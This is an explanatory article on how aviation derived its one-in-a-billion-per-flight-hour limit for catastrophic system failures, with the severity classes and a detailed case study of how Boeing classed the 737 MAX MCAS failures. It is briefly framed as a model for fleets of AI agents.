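# Deriving failure limits from fleet exposure: aviation's one-in-a-billion target and its counterpart for AI agents

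## What the one-in-a-billion figure says and where it came from

Before an airline can fly a new type of airliner, the manufacturer has to convince a regulator that failures in systems such as the flight controls, hydraulics, electrical supply and autopilot will not bring the airplane down. In the United States, that regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Its rule for systems on transport airplanes, section 25.1309 of the federal regulations, requires every catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable". A failure is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Engineers take "extremely improbable" to mean an average probability of about one in a billion, or 10^-9, per hour of flight.

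A failure rate of one in a billion per flight hour is too small to mean much for a single airplane. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, calculates that a hundred years is about 876,000 hours, so an airplane that flew continuously for a century would have less than one chance in a thousand of such a failure. The figure makes sense only for a fleet, meaning all the airplanes of one type in service, which together fly many millions of hours. Many copies of one AI model now run as AI agents, carrying out tasks by taking actions through software tools, and a failure that any one copy will almost never produce may still happen somewhere every week. Aviation has some sixty years of practice in setting limits for this kind of situation.

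### Failure conditions, fleets and flight hours

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), advisory circular 25.1309-1B, contains the current definitions and explains how a manufacturer can show compliance with the rule. It defines a failure as an occurrence that stops a component from working as intended. A display that goes blank has failed, and so has one that shows the wrong altitude. The FAA calls mistakes by pilots, mechanics or designers "errors". An error may cause a failure, but the FAA does not count it as one.

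The limit of 10^-9 applies to a failure condition. A failure condition is the state of the airplane that results from one or more failures or errors, together with the effects on people in or near the airplane. Those effects depend partly on the phase of flight, the weather and outside events. Losing all the cockpit displays while flying in cloud is a typical catastrophic failure condition. Many different combinations of broken parts could cause it, and the limit applies to their combined probability. The FAA allows higher probabilities for less severe failure conditions.

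The probability itself is an average over the whole fleet:

average probability per flight hour = (number of times the failure condition is likely to occur in the entire operating life of all airplanes of the type) ÷ (total hours that all those airplanes will fly)

Suppose that the airplanes of one type will fly 200 million hours between them before the last one retires, and that the manufacturer's engineers predict 0.1 occurrences of some failure condition in all that time. The average probability is 0.1 ÷ 200,000,000, or 5 × 10^-10 per flight hour, which is within the limit. A prediction of two occurrences would give 10^-8, ten times too much. The denominator is the fleet's exposure: the total amount of operation in which the failure could happen. (The FAA also uses the phrase "exposure time" for something narrower, the interval between one moment when a component definitely works and the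 next. If mechanics test a backup pump every 500 hours and nothing else would reveal that it had broken, its exposure time is 500 hours.)

Engineers cannot count the failures of an airplane that has not been built, so they normally calculate the probability that the failure condition occurs during a flight of average length and divide it by the flight's length in hours. If the probability is 2 × 10^-9 on a four-hour flight, the result is again 5 × 10^-10 per hour. The FAA warns that this method does not work unless the risk is proportional to flight time. A slow fluid leak, for instance, may be harmless on an average flight but critical on a longer one. In such cases engineers have to model a flight of average risk, which may be quite different from a flight of average length.

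An extremely improbable failure condition is one that nobody should expect to see during the total operational life of all airplanes of a type. The FAA puts this at "on the order of" 10^-9 per flight hour or less. Because data on how often components fail are seldom precise, it lets engineers treat a factor of three as within that order, so a calculated 3 × 10^-9 can pass. The FAA wants such failures never to occur on any transport airplane to which the rule applies, but it approves airplanes one type at a time, so in practice each manufacturer has to show compliance only for its own type. The chance that the failure occurs somewhere among all types is larger than the chance for any one of them.

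### What the figure does not cover

The 10^-9 figure is far lower than the probability that an airliner crashes in a given hour. It applies separately to each catastrophic failure condition, and the derivation assumes that an airplane has about a hundred of them. Systems are also only one source of accidents. Section 25.1309 does not govern structural strength or handling, so it applies to a stall warning system but not to the airplane's natural behavior in a stall. Other rules cover some dangerous failures inside the engines, such as a rotor bursting through its casing, and the FAA excludes sabotage from the external events that an analysis has to consider. The FAA adds that its values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations".

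Pilot error is missing too. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on the mistakes of flight crews or mechanics. Instead, pilots, engineers and human-factors specialists judge whether a crew would notice the warning and could respond in time without being overloaded. If so, the analysis may assume that the crew responds successfully. For example, if a system fails once in 100,000 hours and crews can handle the failure, it counts as a moderate failure condition, for which that rate is acceptable. But if one crew in a hundred responds incorrectly and crashes, this failure alone causes 10^-7 crashes per hour, a hundred times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. The safety assessment would not include those crashes, because it assumes that the crew responds successfully.

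Design mistakes are hard to fit into the figure for a different reason. Engineers can estimate a worn valve's failure rate from other valves, but a mistake in a program has no such rate. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988) said that it was not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors that remain after development and testing, and it referred manufacturers to a separate standard for software. The 2024 circular still relies on what the FAA calls development assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting errors in requirements, design and implementation, which is more rigorous where a malfunction could do more harm. This process gives confidence that somebody looked for the errors, but it does not produce a probability per flight hour.

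A calculated result below 10^-9 is also not enough by itself, because the rule separately requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophic failure condition, however unlikely that failure is. A "single failure" includes any group of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent, so two pumps that would stop for the same reason count as one. The FAA makes narrow exceptions, for example when it agrees that a theoretical failure is so physically implausible that it will never happen. In the 1988 circular, the FAA wrote that service experience without the failure "may be extensive, but it can never be enough". If relevant experience shows that a failure condition can occur, however, a calculation that puts it below 10^-9 does not make the design acceptable.

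The binding regulation requires catastrophic failure conditions to be "extremely improbable". The FAA last amended it in the final rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024), in force since 26 September 2024. The number 10^-9 comes from the circular, which does not have the force of law. A manufacturer may propose another way of showing compliance, and the word "must" in the circular binds only those who choose its method. The FAA may also ask for more evidence from a manufacturer that has followed the circular exactly. Missing 10^-9 therefore does not in itself break the law, but a manufacturer that missed it by a wide margin would struggle to argue that the failure was extremely improbable.

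### From spare parts to probabilities

For the first decades of civil aviation, regulators set no failure rates. According to Tye and Lloyd's *Is it Safe?* (1981), requirements were simple because systems were simple. The authorities wrote separate requirements for each class of system, often specifying engineering details, and somewhat arbitrarily asked for a duplicate or a standby in case of failure. Vincent quotes an early code that required guards on chain sprockets so that the chain could not jam. A rule like that prevents one known problem, but it stops designers from using a better solution.

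The demand for duplicates came from the principle that no single failure may be catastrophic. The paper *Planning for super safety* explains that since nothing can ever be free of failure, the design has to remain safe when something fails. Designers using this fail-safe approach assume that any one element will break on any flight, and make sure the airplane can still land. The approach needs no statistics, which was a large part of its appeal. It works less well once systems depend on each other. Vincent gives the example of the electrical supply, which fed several other systems needed for safe flight, so combinations of failures soon began to matter. In the 1950s the American code, CAR 4b, required certain systems to keep working after "any probable malfunction", so it already referred to probability, though it gave no number.

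The one-in-a-billion figure came from work on automatic landing. British engineers wanted airliners to land themselves in fog, which meant trusting an autopilot in the last seconds before touchdown. The Air Registration Board, which then set British airworthiness standards, required the risk of a fatal accident during an automatic landing to be less than one in ten million. The source for that requirement is second-hand: Lumsden's *Autoland Development for the VC10* draws on a much later history by a scientist who had worked at Britain's Blind Landing Experimental Unit. The date is better documented. *Reliability, safety and civil aviation* (Tait, 1994) lists the Board's paper on requirements for automatic landing as issued in November 1961.

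No one could plausibly claim that an autopilot of the day would fail less than once in ten million landings. But two autopilots that each fail once in about 3,200 landings will fail together on the same landing only about once in ten million, provided that the failures are independent. Elliott Brothers, who built the system for the Vickers VC10 airliner, took roughly this approach. They installed two autopilots, each with its own monitoring equipment, power supply and circuits, and an automatic switch to the second if the first went wrong. Lumsden reports that this brought the required reliability of one autopilot down to practical levels. He also reports that when the first autopilot disconnected in use, the second was very often slightly out of step with it, and the jolt of the changeover made the second disconnect as well. The disconnections were therefore not independent. Unwanted disconnections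 never became rare enough for landings in the worst visibility, and in 1973 British Airways gave up automatic landing on the VC10, probably in large part because the aircraft's routes seldom needed it.

The Board did not rush to turn its target into formal rules. Mayes explained in *Autolanding and Safety* that the blind-landing criteria were not in the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements, the national rulebook. They were still in technical notes and working drafts, because the Board did not want to invent arbitrary regulations for so new an operation.

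The standard on airworthiness objectives and system analysis for Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, extended the method from one maneuver to the whole airplane. It is dated July 1969 in Tait's references. By the FAA's account, the British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that roughly a tenth of them came from systems, and concluded that all catastrophic failure conditions together should stay below 10^-7 per flight hour. The earlier target was also one in ten million, but per landing, so it covered only a few seconds of each flight, while the new one covered the whole flight. The Concorde standard gave no figure for a single catastrophic failure condition, since the fail-safe principle already ruled out catastrophe from any single failure.

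Regulators adopted the 10^-9 figure because adding up every hazard on Concorde proved too laborious. They instead assumed there were no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the 10^-7 equally among them. The FAA places this step in the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements, but elsewhere in the same history it describes its own values as unchanged from those of the Concorde program. Both statements can be true if the figure grew out of Concorde's certification and first appeared as a rule in the British requirements.

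The FAA's history credits all this to the British Civil Aviation Authority, which seems to be the wrong name. Tait's references list the Air Registration Board as the publisher of the 1961 paper, a proposed method for assessing systems in January 1969, and a new issue of the British requirements in November 1971. The Civil Aviation Authority first appears there in December 1976. Lloyd, writing as a member of the Board in *The Safety and Reliability of Complex Systems*, described the approach to automatic landing and supersonic aircraft as the Board's own.

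### The American and European versions

The FAA put its basic criteria for system safety into section 25.1309 in 1970. It attached numbers to them in its first circular, on 7 September 1982, adopting most of the British probabilities. Designers were adding more and more functions whose loss would be catastrophic, and the FAA wanted to ensure that this did not make a catastrophic accident more likely. A new circular replaced the first in June 1988 and kept its values. By then Tye and Lloyd had written that system safety requirements often took the form of a maximum permissible probability, which would have been a novelty twenty-five years earlier.

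In the 1980s the FAA and the Joint Aviation Authorities, a group of European regulators, aligned their rules and guidance. Both used the same probabilities, but the European side had one more severity class. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) took over the European standard for large airplanes, now called CS-25, and issued its first edition in October 2003. According to the FAA's final rule, that edition already contained recommendations from a joint working group that the FAA did not adopt until 2024. EASA added further recommendations, including some on hidden failures, in January 2020, again ahead of the FAA. The delay mattered to manufacturers because anyone who wants approval in both the US and Europe has to satisfy both texts wherever they differ. Most of the organizations that commented on the FAA's proposal asked it to move closer to EASA's wording, and it largely did.

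The 10^-9 figure has stayed the same through all these revisions. The FAA's reason is that airplanes designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. This record is good evidence for the combination of fail-safe design, engineering judgment and numerical limits, but much weaker evidence for the number, because the record of airliners designed to one value cannot show how they would have fared under another.

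## Setting an accident rate for the whole airplane and dividing it among failures

The limit of 10^-9 per flight hour comes from one multiplication and one division:

limit for one failure condition = tolerable accident rate × share of accidents caused by systems ÷ number of catastrophic failure conditions

With the British values from Concorde's certification, the limit is 10^-6 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10^-9. The 10^-6 is the tolerable rate of severe accidents from all causes. The 0.1 is the share of that rate allotted to the airplane's systems, and dividing by 100 splits that share among the ways those systems could cause a catastrophe. An error in any input changes the limit by the same factor, so an accident rate three times too high gives a limit three times too high. Regulators later used the same formula with other values for small airplanes.

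### The accident rate

The FAA does not explain how the British regulators arrived at one severe accident per million flight hours. In Europe, the Joint Aviation Authorities issued a counterpart to the FAA's 1988 circular that attributes the same figure to "historical evidence" and restricts it to operational and airframe-related causes. Neither document gives the counts of accidents and hours behind the figure.

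Other figures agree with it only loosely. Vincent puts the worldwide rate in the 1970s at roughly four accidents per million hours. The nonprofit Flight Safety Foundation cites Boeing data in which commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five in 1969. Jets have averaged about two hours per departure over their whole history, so five per million departures would be about 2.5 per million hours. The rate was also falling so quickly that the figure regulators arrived at depended heavily on which years they looked at.

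They could accept a rough figure because they were not trying to work out how much risk passengers ought to bear. The European document argues that systems in new designs should not cause serious accidents more often than systems already did, which can be checked against the accident record. Vincent starts from the same principle, but a tenth of his four accidents per million hours would be 4 × 10^-7, and he writes that the objective was set lower, at 10^-7, because it ought to improve safety. The target therefore held new airplanes to the existing standard in the FAA's account but demanded a fourfold improvement in Vincent's. The two accounts cannot both be exact, and they may agree on 10^-7 partly because it is a convenient round number.

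The choice of flight hours as the unit also affects the result. Vincent prefers hours because time exposed to a risk is easiest to relate to the rest of life. But accidents are not spread evenly over a flight. According to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), landing takes about 1 percent of a 1.5-hour flight but accounted for 35 percent of fatal accidents between 2016 and 2025, while cruise takes 57 percent of the time and accounted for 10 percent. MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability*, an unsigned web page, gives the example of a system that can fail dangerously only in the first half hour. If the system just meets a limit of 10^-9 per hour on an airplane that makes ten-hour flights, its rate is 5 × 10^-9 on an airplane that makes two-hour flights, because that airplane takes off five times as often in the same number of hours.

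### The share for aircraft systems

The British figure of 10 percent was also a rough estimate. The remaining 90 percent covered everything else, including pilot error, weather and structural failure, and regulators did not let new systems use any of it.

The share is similar but higher among recent accidents. Boeing's regional tables list 31 fatal accidents for 2016–2025, and five of them, or 16 percent, are categorized mainly as system or component failures. Two of the five were engine failures, and some engine failures fall under rules other than section 25.1309.

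The share depends a good deal on how investigators and statisticians classify accidents. Each of the 31 has a single main category, although many accidents have several causes. For example, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down on two 737 MAX airplanes, operated by Lion Air of Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines in 2019, and both crashed. Boeing's tables list one system failure, with 157 deaths, for eastern and southern Africa, which matches the Ethiopian crash. They list none for Asia and the Pacific, so the Lion Air crash must be in another category, almost certainly loss of control in flight. Counting it as a system failure would raise the share to 19 percent. If all six loss-of-control accidents had begun with a system failure, which is unlikely, the share would be 35 percent.

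### One hundred equal shares

The number of conditions had the least supporting evidence. According to the European document, the authorities "arbitrarily" assumed that an airplane has about 100 failure conditions that would prevent it from continuing to fly and landing safely.

With this number, the regulators avoided the laborious sum they had attempted on Concorde. The European document gives another reason to avoid it, which would apply even if the sum were easy. Nobody can tell whether a design meets a combined target of 10^-7 until engineers have analyzed every system in the airplane numerically. The designers of an autopilot would not know how reliable it had to be until the designers of the hydraulics and electrical supply had finished, whereas with a fixed share of 10^-9 they know from the start.

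Adding up the shares is mathematically sound. If 100 independent conditions each have a probability of 10^-9 in a given hour, the probability that at least one occurs is 1 − (1 − 10^-9)^100, which is about 5 × 10^-15 below the sum of the shares, 10^-7. If some conditions tend to occur together, the sum overstates the risk by more. MathPages expresses the same allocation over 10 million flight hours, in which the target allows about one catastrophic accident from systems and each condition may have a 1 percent chance of causing one.

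Checking the total failure rate and checking each failure condition against its share can give opposite results for the same design. Suppose an airplane has 60 catastrophic failure conditions at 10^-10 per hour and ten at 5 × 10^-9. The total is 5.6 × 10^-8, which is under the 10^-7 target, but the design fails the second check because each of the ten worst conditions exceeds its 10^-9 share. Another airplane might have 150 conditions at 9 × 10^-10. Each is within its share, but the total is 1.35 × 10^-7, which exceeds the target.

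A summed target would let the first manufacturer concentrate on cheap improvements and accept a somewhat higher risk elsewhere. It would also make every approval provisional, since a change to one system could use up the margin that another relied on. Overlooking a failure condition would lower the calculated total, which would allow the other systems to be less reliable. With equal shares, an overlooked condition still goes unchecked, but the limits on the others stay the same.

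Probabilities are still added within each failure condition. In an FAA example, seven different combinations of broken parts can produce the same catastrophic condition, and the FAA requires the sum of their probabilities to be on the order of 10^-9 per flight hour. The sum is about 2.2 × 10^-9 for a 2.5-hour flight, or 0.9 × 10^-9 per hour. Manufacturers also review the separate system assessments together in an aircraft safety assessment, to verify that the whole airplane meets the requirements. The FAA does not mention a combined probability in its description of this step.

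### Today's accident rates and other inputs

Airliners now crash much less often than they did when the regulators chose one per million hours. IATA (2026), the international airline association, reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016. Boeing counted 78.3 million jet flight hours and 33.1 million departures in 2025, or about 2.4 hours per departure. At that length, IATA's 2021–2025 rate is equivalent to one fatal accident per 13 million hours, or 7.5 × 10^-8 per hour. IATA also counts turboprops, which probably make shorter flights, so the hourly rate for its fleet may be a little higher.

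Boeing's own accident count gives a lower rate. According to Boeing figures reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, Western-built jets had flown 1.26 billion hours by the end of 2014. The total by the end of 2025 was 1.969 billion. Subtracting the first total and roughly 60 million hours for 2015 leaves about 650 million hours for 2016–2025. Boeing counts 31 fatal accidents in that period, or one per 21 million hours, which is about 5 × 10^-8 per hour. The count excludes accidents whose cause is still undetermined, including the 2025 Air India crash that killed 241 people on board, but one more accident would barely change the rate.

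Figures from single years are of little use here, because fatal accidents are so few that differences in which flights are counted can reverse the trend. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, counted ten fatal accidents in 2024 and four in 2025, a fall from 0.27 to 0.11 per million departures. IATA's count rose from seven to eight over the same two years. ICAO's data cover only scheduled flights, while IATA also includes some charter and repositioning flights.

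The table shows how the limit changes with the inputs.

| Assumption | Accident rate per flight hour | Systems' share | Conditions | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values used for Concorde | 10^-6 | 10% | 100 | 1 × 10^-9 |
| Vincent's rate for the 1970s | 4 × 10^-6 | 10% | 100 | 4 × 10^-9 |
| Larger share for systems | 10^-6 | 30% | 100 | 3 × 10^-9 |
| More conditions | 10^-6 | 10% | 300 | 3.3 × 10^-10 |
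| Larger share and more conditions | 10^-6 | 30% | 300 | 1 × 10^-9 |
| Rate from IATA, 2021–2025 | 7.5 × 10^-8 | 10% | 100 | 7.5 × 10^-11 |
| Rate from Boeing, 2016–2025 | 5 × 10^-8 | 10% | 100 | 5 × 10^-11 |
| Rate and share from Boeing, more conditions | 5 × 10^-8 | 16% | 300 | 2.7 × 10^-11 |

Tripling either the share or the number of conditions changes the limit by a factor of three, which is as much as the FAA already tolerates in a calculated result. Tripling both leaves the limit unchanged. But using today's accident rate would make the limit 13 to 20 times stricter.

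The fatal accident rate from all causes is now lower than the 10^-7 that the derivation allows for systems alone. At that rate, system failures on the world's large jets would have caused about eight catastrophic accidents in 2025, but Boeing lists only three fatal accidents of any kind that year. So 10^-7 can no longer describe what passengers tolerate from aircraft systems, whether or not it did in the 1960s.

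If new designs should do no worse than existing ones, as the European document argued, regulators should lower the limit to match the accident record. Five system and component accidents in about 650 million hours is a rate of about 8 × 10^-9 per hour, or 8 × 10^-11 for each of 100 conditions. But the accident rate fell without any change in the limit, so a stricter limit may not be what makes airplanes safer, and compliance would be harder to demonstrate. The FAA says its values are not accident-rate goals, but this does not address what accident rate they now imply.

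### Airplanes with more than a hundred conditions

The assumed count of 100 catastrophic failure conditions may be too low for a modern airliner. Its flight controls, displays and engines share computers, power and data, and more functions are critical than in the 1960s. If such an airplane has 300 catastrophic failure conditions and each one just meets 10^-9, the total is 3 × 10^-7, three times the target.

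One reply is that the number of catastrophic failure conditions has not grown. Ladkin (2024) wrote in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a message to a system safety mailing list, that the conditions are the ones Lloyd and Tye described in 1982 and only the ways of reaching them have changed. Vincent notes that there are few of these conditions at the level of the whole airplane, such as losing control beyond recovery or losing all flight displays in cloud. On this view, a new software fault that could push the nose down is another cause of an existing condition. It has to share that condition's 10^-9 with all the other causes, so the total does not rise.

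This works only if engineers define the conditions broadly. If they list a jammed elevator, a runaway trim motor and a faulty software command as three conditions, each gets its own 10^-9 limit, and the airplane is allowed to lose control three times as often as if they were listed as one. The FAA has manufacturers look for failure conditions at the level of the airplane, the system and the individual piece of equipment, so a long list is easy to produce. The count depends partly on how engineers group failures, so the assumption of one hundred conditions has no fixed meaning without a rule for what counts as one.

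The other reply is that there may be more than a hundred conditions, but most fall well below their limit. The ban on catastrophic single failures makes this likely. Suppose that a function depends on identical channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours. Two independent channels fail in the same hour with a probability of 10^-8, which is too high. A third lowers the probability to 10^-12, a thousand times better than required, and the designer can only get a figure in between by finding better parts. Shared causes usually keep the real figure well above 10^-12. If 30 of 300 conditions were at the limit and the other 270 averaged a tenth of it, the total would be 5.7 × 10^-8, still within the target.

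Service experience supports the same conclusion. The rate of 8 × 10^-9 for system and component accidents is about a thirteenth of 10^-7. Counting all six loss-of-control accidents as system failures would raise it to about 1.7 × 10^-8, still about a sixth of 10^-7. But older types did much of that flying, so it is weaker evidence about a new design in which many functions depend on the same computers. For such an airplane, the reply rests on engineering judgment unless the manufacturer adds up the airplane's catastrophic failure conditions, a calculation the regulators abandoned for Concorde.

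## Scaling the limit to the severity of the failure

The derivation from the accident rate gives a limit only for catastrophic failure conditions. Most failures on an airliner are far less serious, and making a harmless fault as rare as a fatal one would waste effort. The FAA therefore sorts failure conditions into classes by the harm they could do, and allows each class to occur a hundred times as often as the next more serious one.

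### The classes and their limits

Four severity classes have a limit, and a fifth, "no safety effect", has none. The Boeing 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) provides an example of each of the four. This software pushed the nose down before the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It acted only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor reported too high an angle.

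Two 2019 reviews describe how Boeing rated MCAS failures before the crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, wrote *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, wrote *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*. The examples in the table are Boeing's ratings.

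| Class | Effect | Limit per flight hour | Example from the 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | 10^-3 | MCAS stops working |
| Major | Significantly smaller margin or more work, possibly injuries | 10^-5 | MCAS pushes the nose down when it should not, in normal flight |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10^-7 | MCAS malfunctions in conditions that airliners seldom fly in |
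| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | 10^-9 | One angle-of-attack sensor fails and the other gives a false reading |

Like the catastrophic limit, the others are only "on the order of" the stated figures. For a major condition, the FAA accepts a calculated result up to twice the limit, or 2 × 10^-5. For hazardous and catastrophic conditions, it accepts up to three times the limit, and sometimes more, since many details of the method can affect such small probabilities. It does not ask for a calculation for minor conditions, and considers that airliners meet that limit if their manufacturers follow common industry practice.

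The FAA also describes the permitted frequencies in words. A minor condition may occur at least once in the life of every airplane. A major one should not occur on every airplane but may occur several times among a number of airplanes of the type, and a hazardous one may occur a few times in the life of the whole type. The numerical limits fit these descriptions fairly well. An airplane that flies 60,000 hours would, on average, experience a condition at the minor limit about 60 times and one at the major limit 0.6 times. A condition at the hazardous limit would occur about six times among a thousand such airplanes.

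### Expected deaths under the inverse rule

The FAA calls the relationship between probability and severity "inverse". This could mean that a failure a hundred times as harmful must be a hundred times as rare, so that every class adds the same expected harm. Counting deaths can test this reading only for the two most severe classes, because minor and major conditions should not kill anyone. A hazardous condition can kill one person at most, since two deaths make it catastrophic. The death tolls below are illustrative, except for the 189 deaths on the Lion Air flight.

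| Failure condition exactly at its limit | Average deaths per event | Events per billion flight hours | Expected deaths per billion flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous, kills one person in every tenth event | 0.1 | 100 | 10 |
| Hazardous, kills one person every time | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Catastrophic, two deaths | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Catastrophic, 100 deaths | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Catastrophic, as on Lion Air | 189 | 1 | 189 |
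| Catastrophic, 400 deaths | 400 | 1 | 400 |

The rule requires a catastrophic condition to be a hundred times as rare as a hazardous one. If a hazardous condition always kills one person, this makes expected deaths equal only when the catastrophic condition kills a hundred. Below that number, the rule is stricter than equal treatment of each death would require, and for a condition that kills two people it is fifty times stricter. Above it, the rule is more lenient, and a condition that kills 400 is allowed four times as many expected deaths as the hazardous one. If hazardous conditions kill someone in only one event out of ten, expected deaths are equal when the catastrophic condition kills ten, so the rule is more lenient than equal treatment for almost any crash of a full airliner.

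The scale stops at 10^-9, so a failure that kills two people has the same limit as one that kills several hundred. The rule therefore reflects no special aversion to very large accidents. For a failure that kills 400 people, keeping expected deaths at 100 per billion hours would require a limit of 2.5 × 10^-10, and the limit would have to be lower still if regulators thought one crash with 400 deaths was worse than 400 accidents with one death each.

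The best argument for stopping there is that an individual passenger's risk does not depend on the size of the airplane. If a failure at the catastrophic limit kills everyone on board, each person's chance of dying from it is one in a billion per hour, however many others are in the cabin. The hazardous limit gives a similar result, since one death among 150 people at 10^-7 per hour is an average individual risk of about 7 × 10^-10 per hour. This argument does not cover failures that kill only a few of the people on board. If a failure at the catastrophic limit kills two passengers out of 200, each person's average risk is only 10^-11 per hour, a hundred times less than in a total loss. A stricter limit would also be hard to ask for in practice, because a catastrophic failure is already not expected during the life of the airplane type.

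These comparisons are for single failure conditions. The total for each class also depends on how many conditions it contains, which the rule does not limit. For example, an airplane with three times as many hazardous conditions as catastrophic ones could have three times as many expected hazardous events as the table implies.

Expected harm is equal across the nonfatal classes only if one hazardous event is as bad as a hundred major ones or ten thousand minor ones. Nobody can check this against the definitions, because they describe the loss of safety margin with words like "slight," "significant" and "large."

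### How Boeing classed MCAS

Engineers and pilots have to choose the class by judgment. If they choose one class too low, the limit is a hundred times too lax, a bigger error than any of the alternative accident rates, shares or counts in the derivation would cause. The class also determines how much analysis the manufacturer has to do. According to the Indonesian accident report, as quoted by AirInsight, Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation as major, so it did not have to trace the effects of each component's failure upward through the system or work backward from the activation to its possible causes. Those analyses are compulsory only for hazardous and catastrophic conditions.

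The "major" rating depended on how Boeing assumed pilots would respond. According to the NTSB, Boeing assumed that they would quickly notice the trim wheel turning, the nose dropping or the control column becoming heavy. They could then hold the airplane level with the column or reverse the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel. If the stabilizer kept moving, they would recognize a runaway stabilizer and follow the procedure for it, which includes switching off the electric trim. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

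Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond quickly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seemed to allow one second for a pilot to recognize a malfunction and three more to react, figures that the FAA had written for test pilots. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move the stabilizer about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. But one full MCAS command was 2.5 degrees and took more than nine seconds. The review found no studies that supported the FAA's times, and it cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

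Boeing had pilots assess the malfunction in a simulator, but the simulation reproduced only the stabilizer's movement and not a false angle-of-attack reading, which would have caused other warnings. On both accident flights, the captain's control column shook, as it does to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered it each time, but not fully the last few times. Boeing had judged that repeated activations were no worse than a single one, because it assumed the pilots would restore the trim after each.

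The two accounts of the simulator tests do not quite agree. The NTSB reports that the tests included MCAS moving the stabilizer to its limit. It also reports that Boeing had pilots reassess the hazard after extending MCAS to low speeds in 2016, and that the hazard's class did not change. According to AirlineRatings, Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had not tested the full 2.5 degrees at low speed. Perhaps the earlier tests used a smaller maximum. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after the extension to low speeds.

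### One sensor and the wrong limit

The 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS acted on the reading of one without comparing it with the other. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that the Indonesian report lists this among nine contributing factors.

The severity class strongly affected whether such a design could pass. Suppose that a sensor gives a falsely high reading once in 200,000 hours, or 5 × 10^-6 per hour (an illustrative rate). If unintended activation is a major condition, one sensor is enough, because the rate is half the limit. If it is hazardous, the rate is 50 times too high, and the designer probably needs a second sensor for comparison. If it is catastrophic, a one-sensor design cannot pass however reliable the sensor is, because no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe.

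Boeing rated one MCAS failure as hazardous when it occurred at speeds or in maneuvers outside normal flight. But it multiplied the failure's probability by 10^-3, the chance that the airplane would be flying in those conditions. The system then needed a failure rate of only 10^-4 per hour to meet the hazardous limit of 10^-7 per hour. That rate is weaker than the 10^-5 that the major rating already required. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that this was not a standard way to comply with section 25.1309, and that the FAA had intended the factor for choosing flight tests.

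Boeing took another shortcut when it analyzed failures across systems. It looked only at what it considered the worst case for the sensors, in which one fails and the other gives a false reading. It had already classed this case as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. But a false reading from one sensor, which Boeing had considered milder, could now make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

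Boeing's confidence in pilots had some basis in experience. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019) says that the assumption about runaway trim had worked for sixty years, since the Boeing 707. On those airplanes, pulling back on the control column stopped the stabilizer. On the MAX, it did not stop MCAS. The blog concludes that the failure should have been classed as hazardous, but the outcomes suggest it was catastrophic. On the Lion Air airplane's previous flight, a different crew faced the same sensor fault, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. Two of the three crews who faced the malfunction on these flights crashed. Three flights are far too few to estimate a rate, but if two-thirds of such faults ended in a crash and the fault occurred 5 × 10^-6 times per hour, there would be about 3 × 10^-6 crashes per hour, more than 3,000 times the catastrophic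 limit.

### What changed after the crashes

The FAA's first response to the Lion Air crash still depended on pilots. In November 2018 it ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the effects of a false sensor reading and told crews to switch off the electric trim and leave it off. In December it forecast further MAX crashes in a risk assessment later discussed in U.S. House hearings. The Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently did switch off the trim in March 2019, but by then the stabilizer was so far out of position that the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data suggest that about half a minute before impact the trim was on again and MCAS moved the stabilizer once more. The Joint Authorities Technical Review explained that turning the stabilizer by hand takes more force at higher speed and when it is further out of trim, so a correct action may not be enough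 if it comes late.

The first three safety issues in the FAA's (2022) summary of its review of the redesigned MAX were the single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of stabilizer movement that MCAS could order. These were faults in one airplane, but the NTSB thought that the method of classification also needed to change. It recommended that manufacturers of all US-certified airliners consider every alert a failure could set off before they assume that pilots will respond correctly, and that the FAA develop better methods for testing such assumptions. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA recheck every major hazard that relies mainly on crew action, in case it is potentially catastrophic.

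Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. According to the FAA, section 115 told the agency to emphasize clear documentation of certain technical details, failure modes and pilot response times. The FAA says its 2024 circular carries out this instruction. If the crew may not respond as expected, manufacturers who follow the circular have to consider the consequences and work out which tasks or systems to change.

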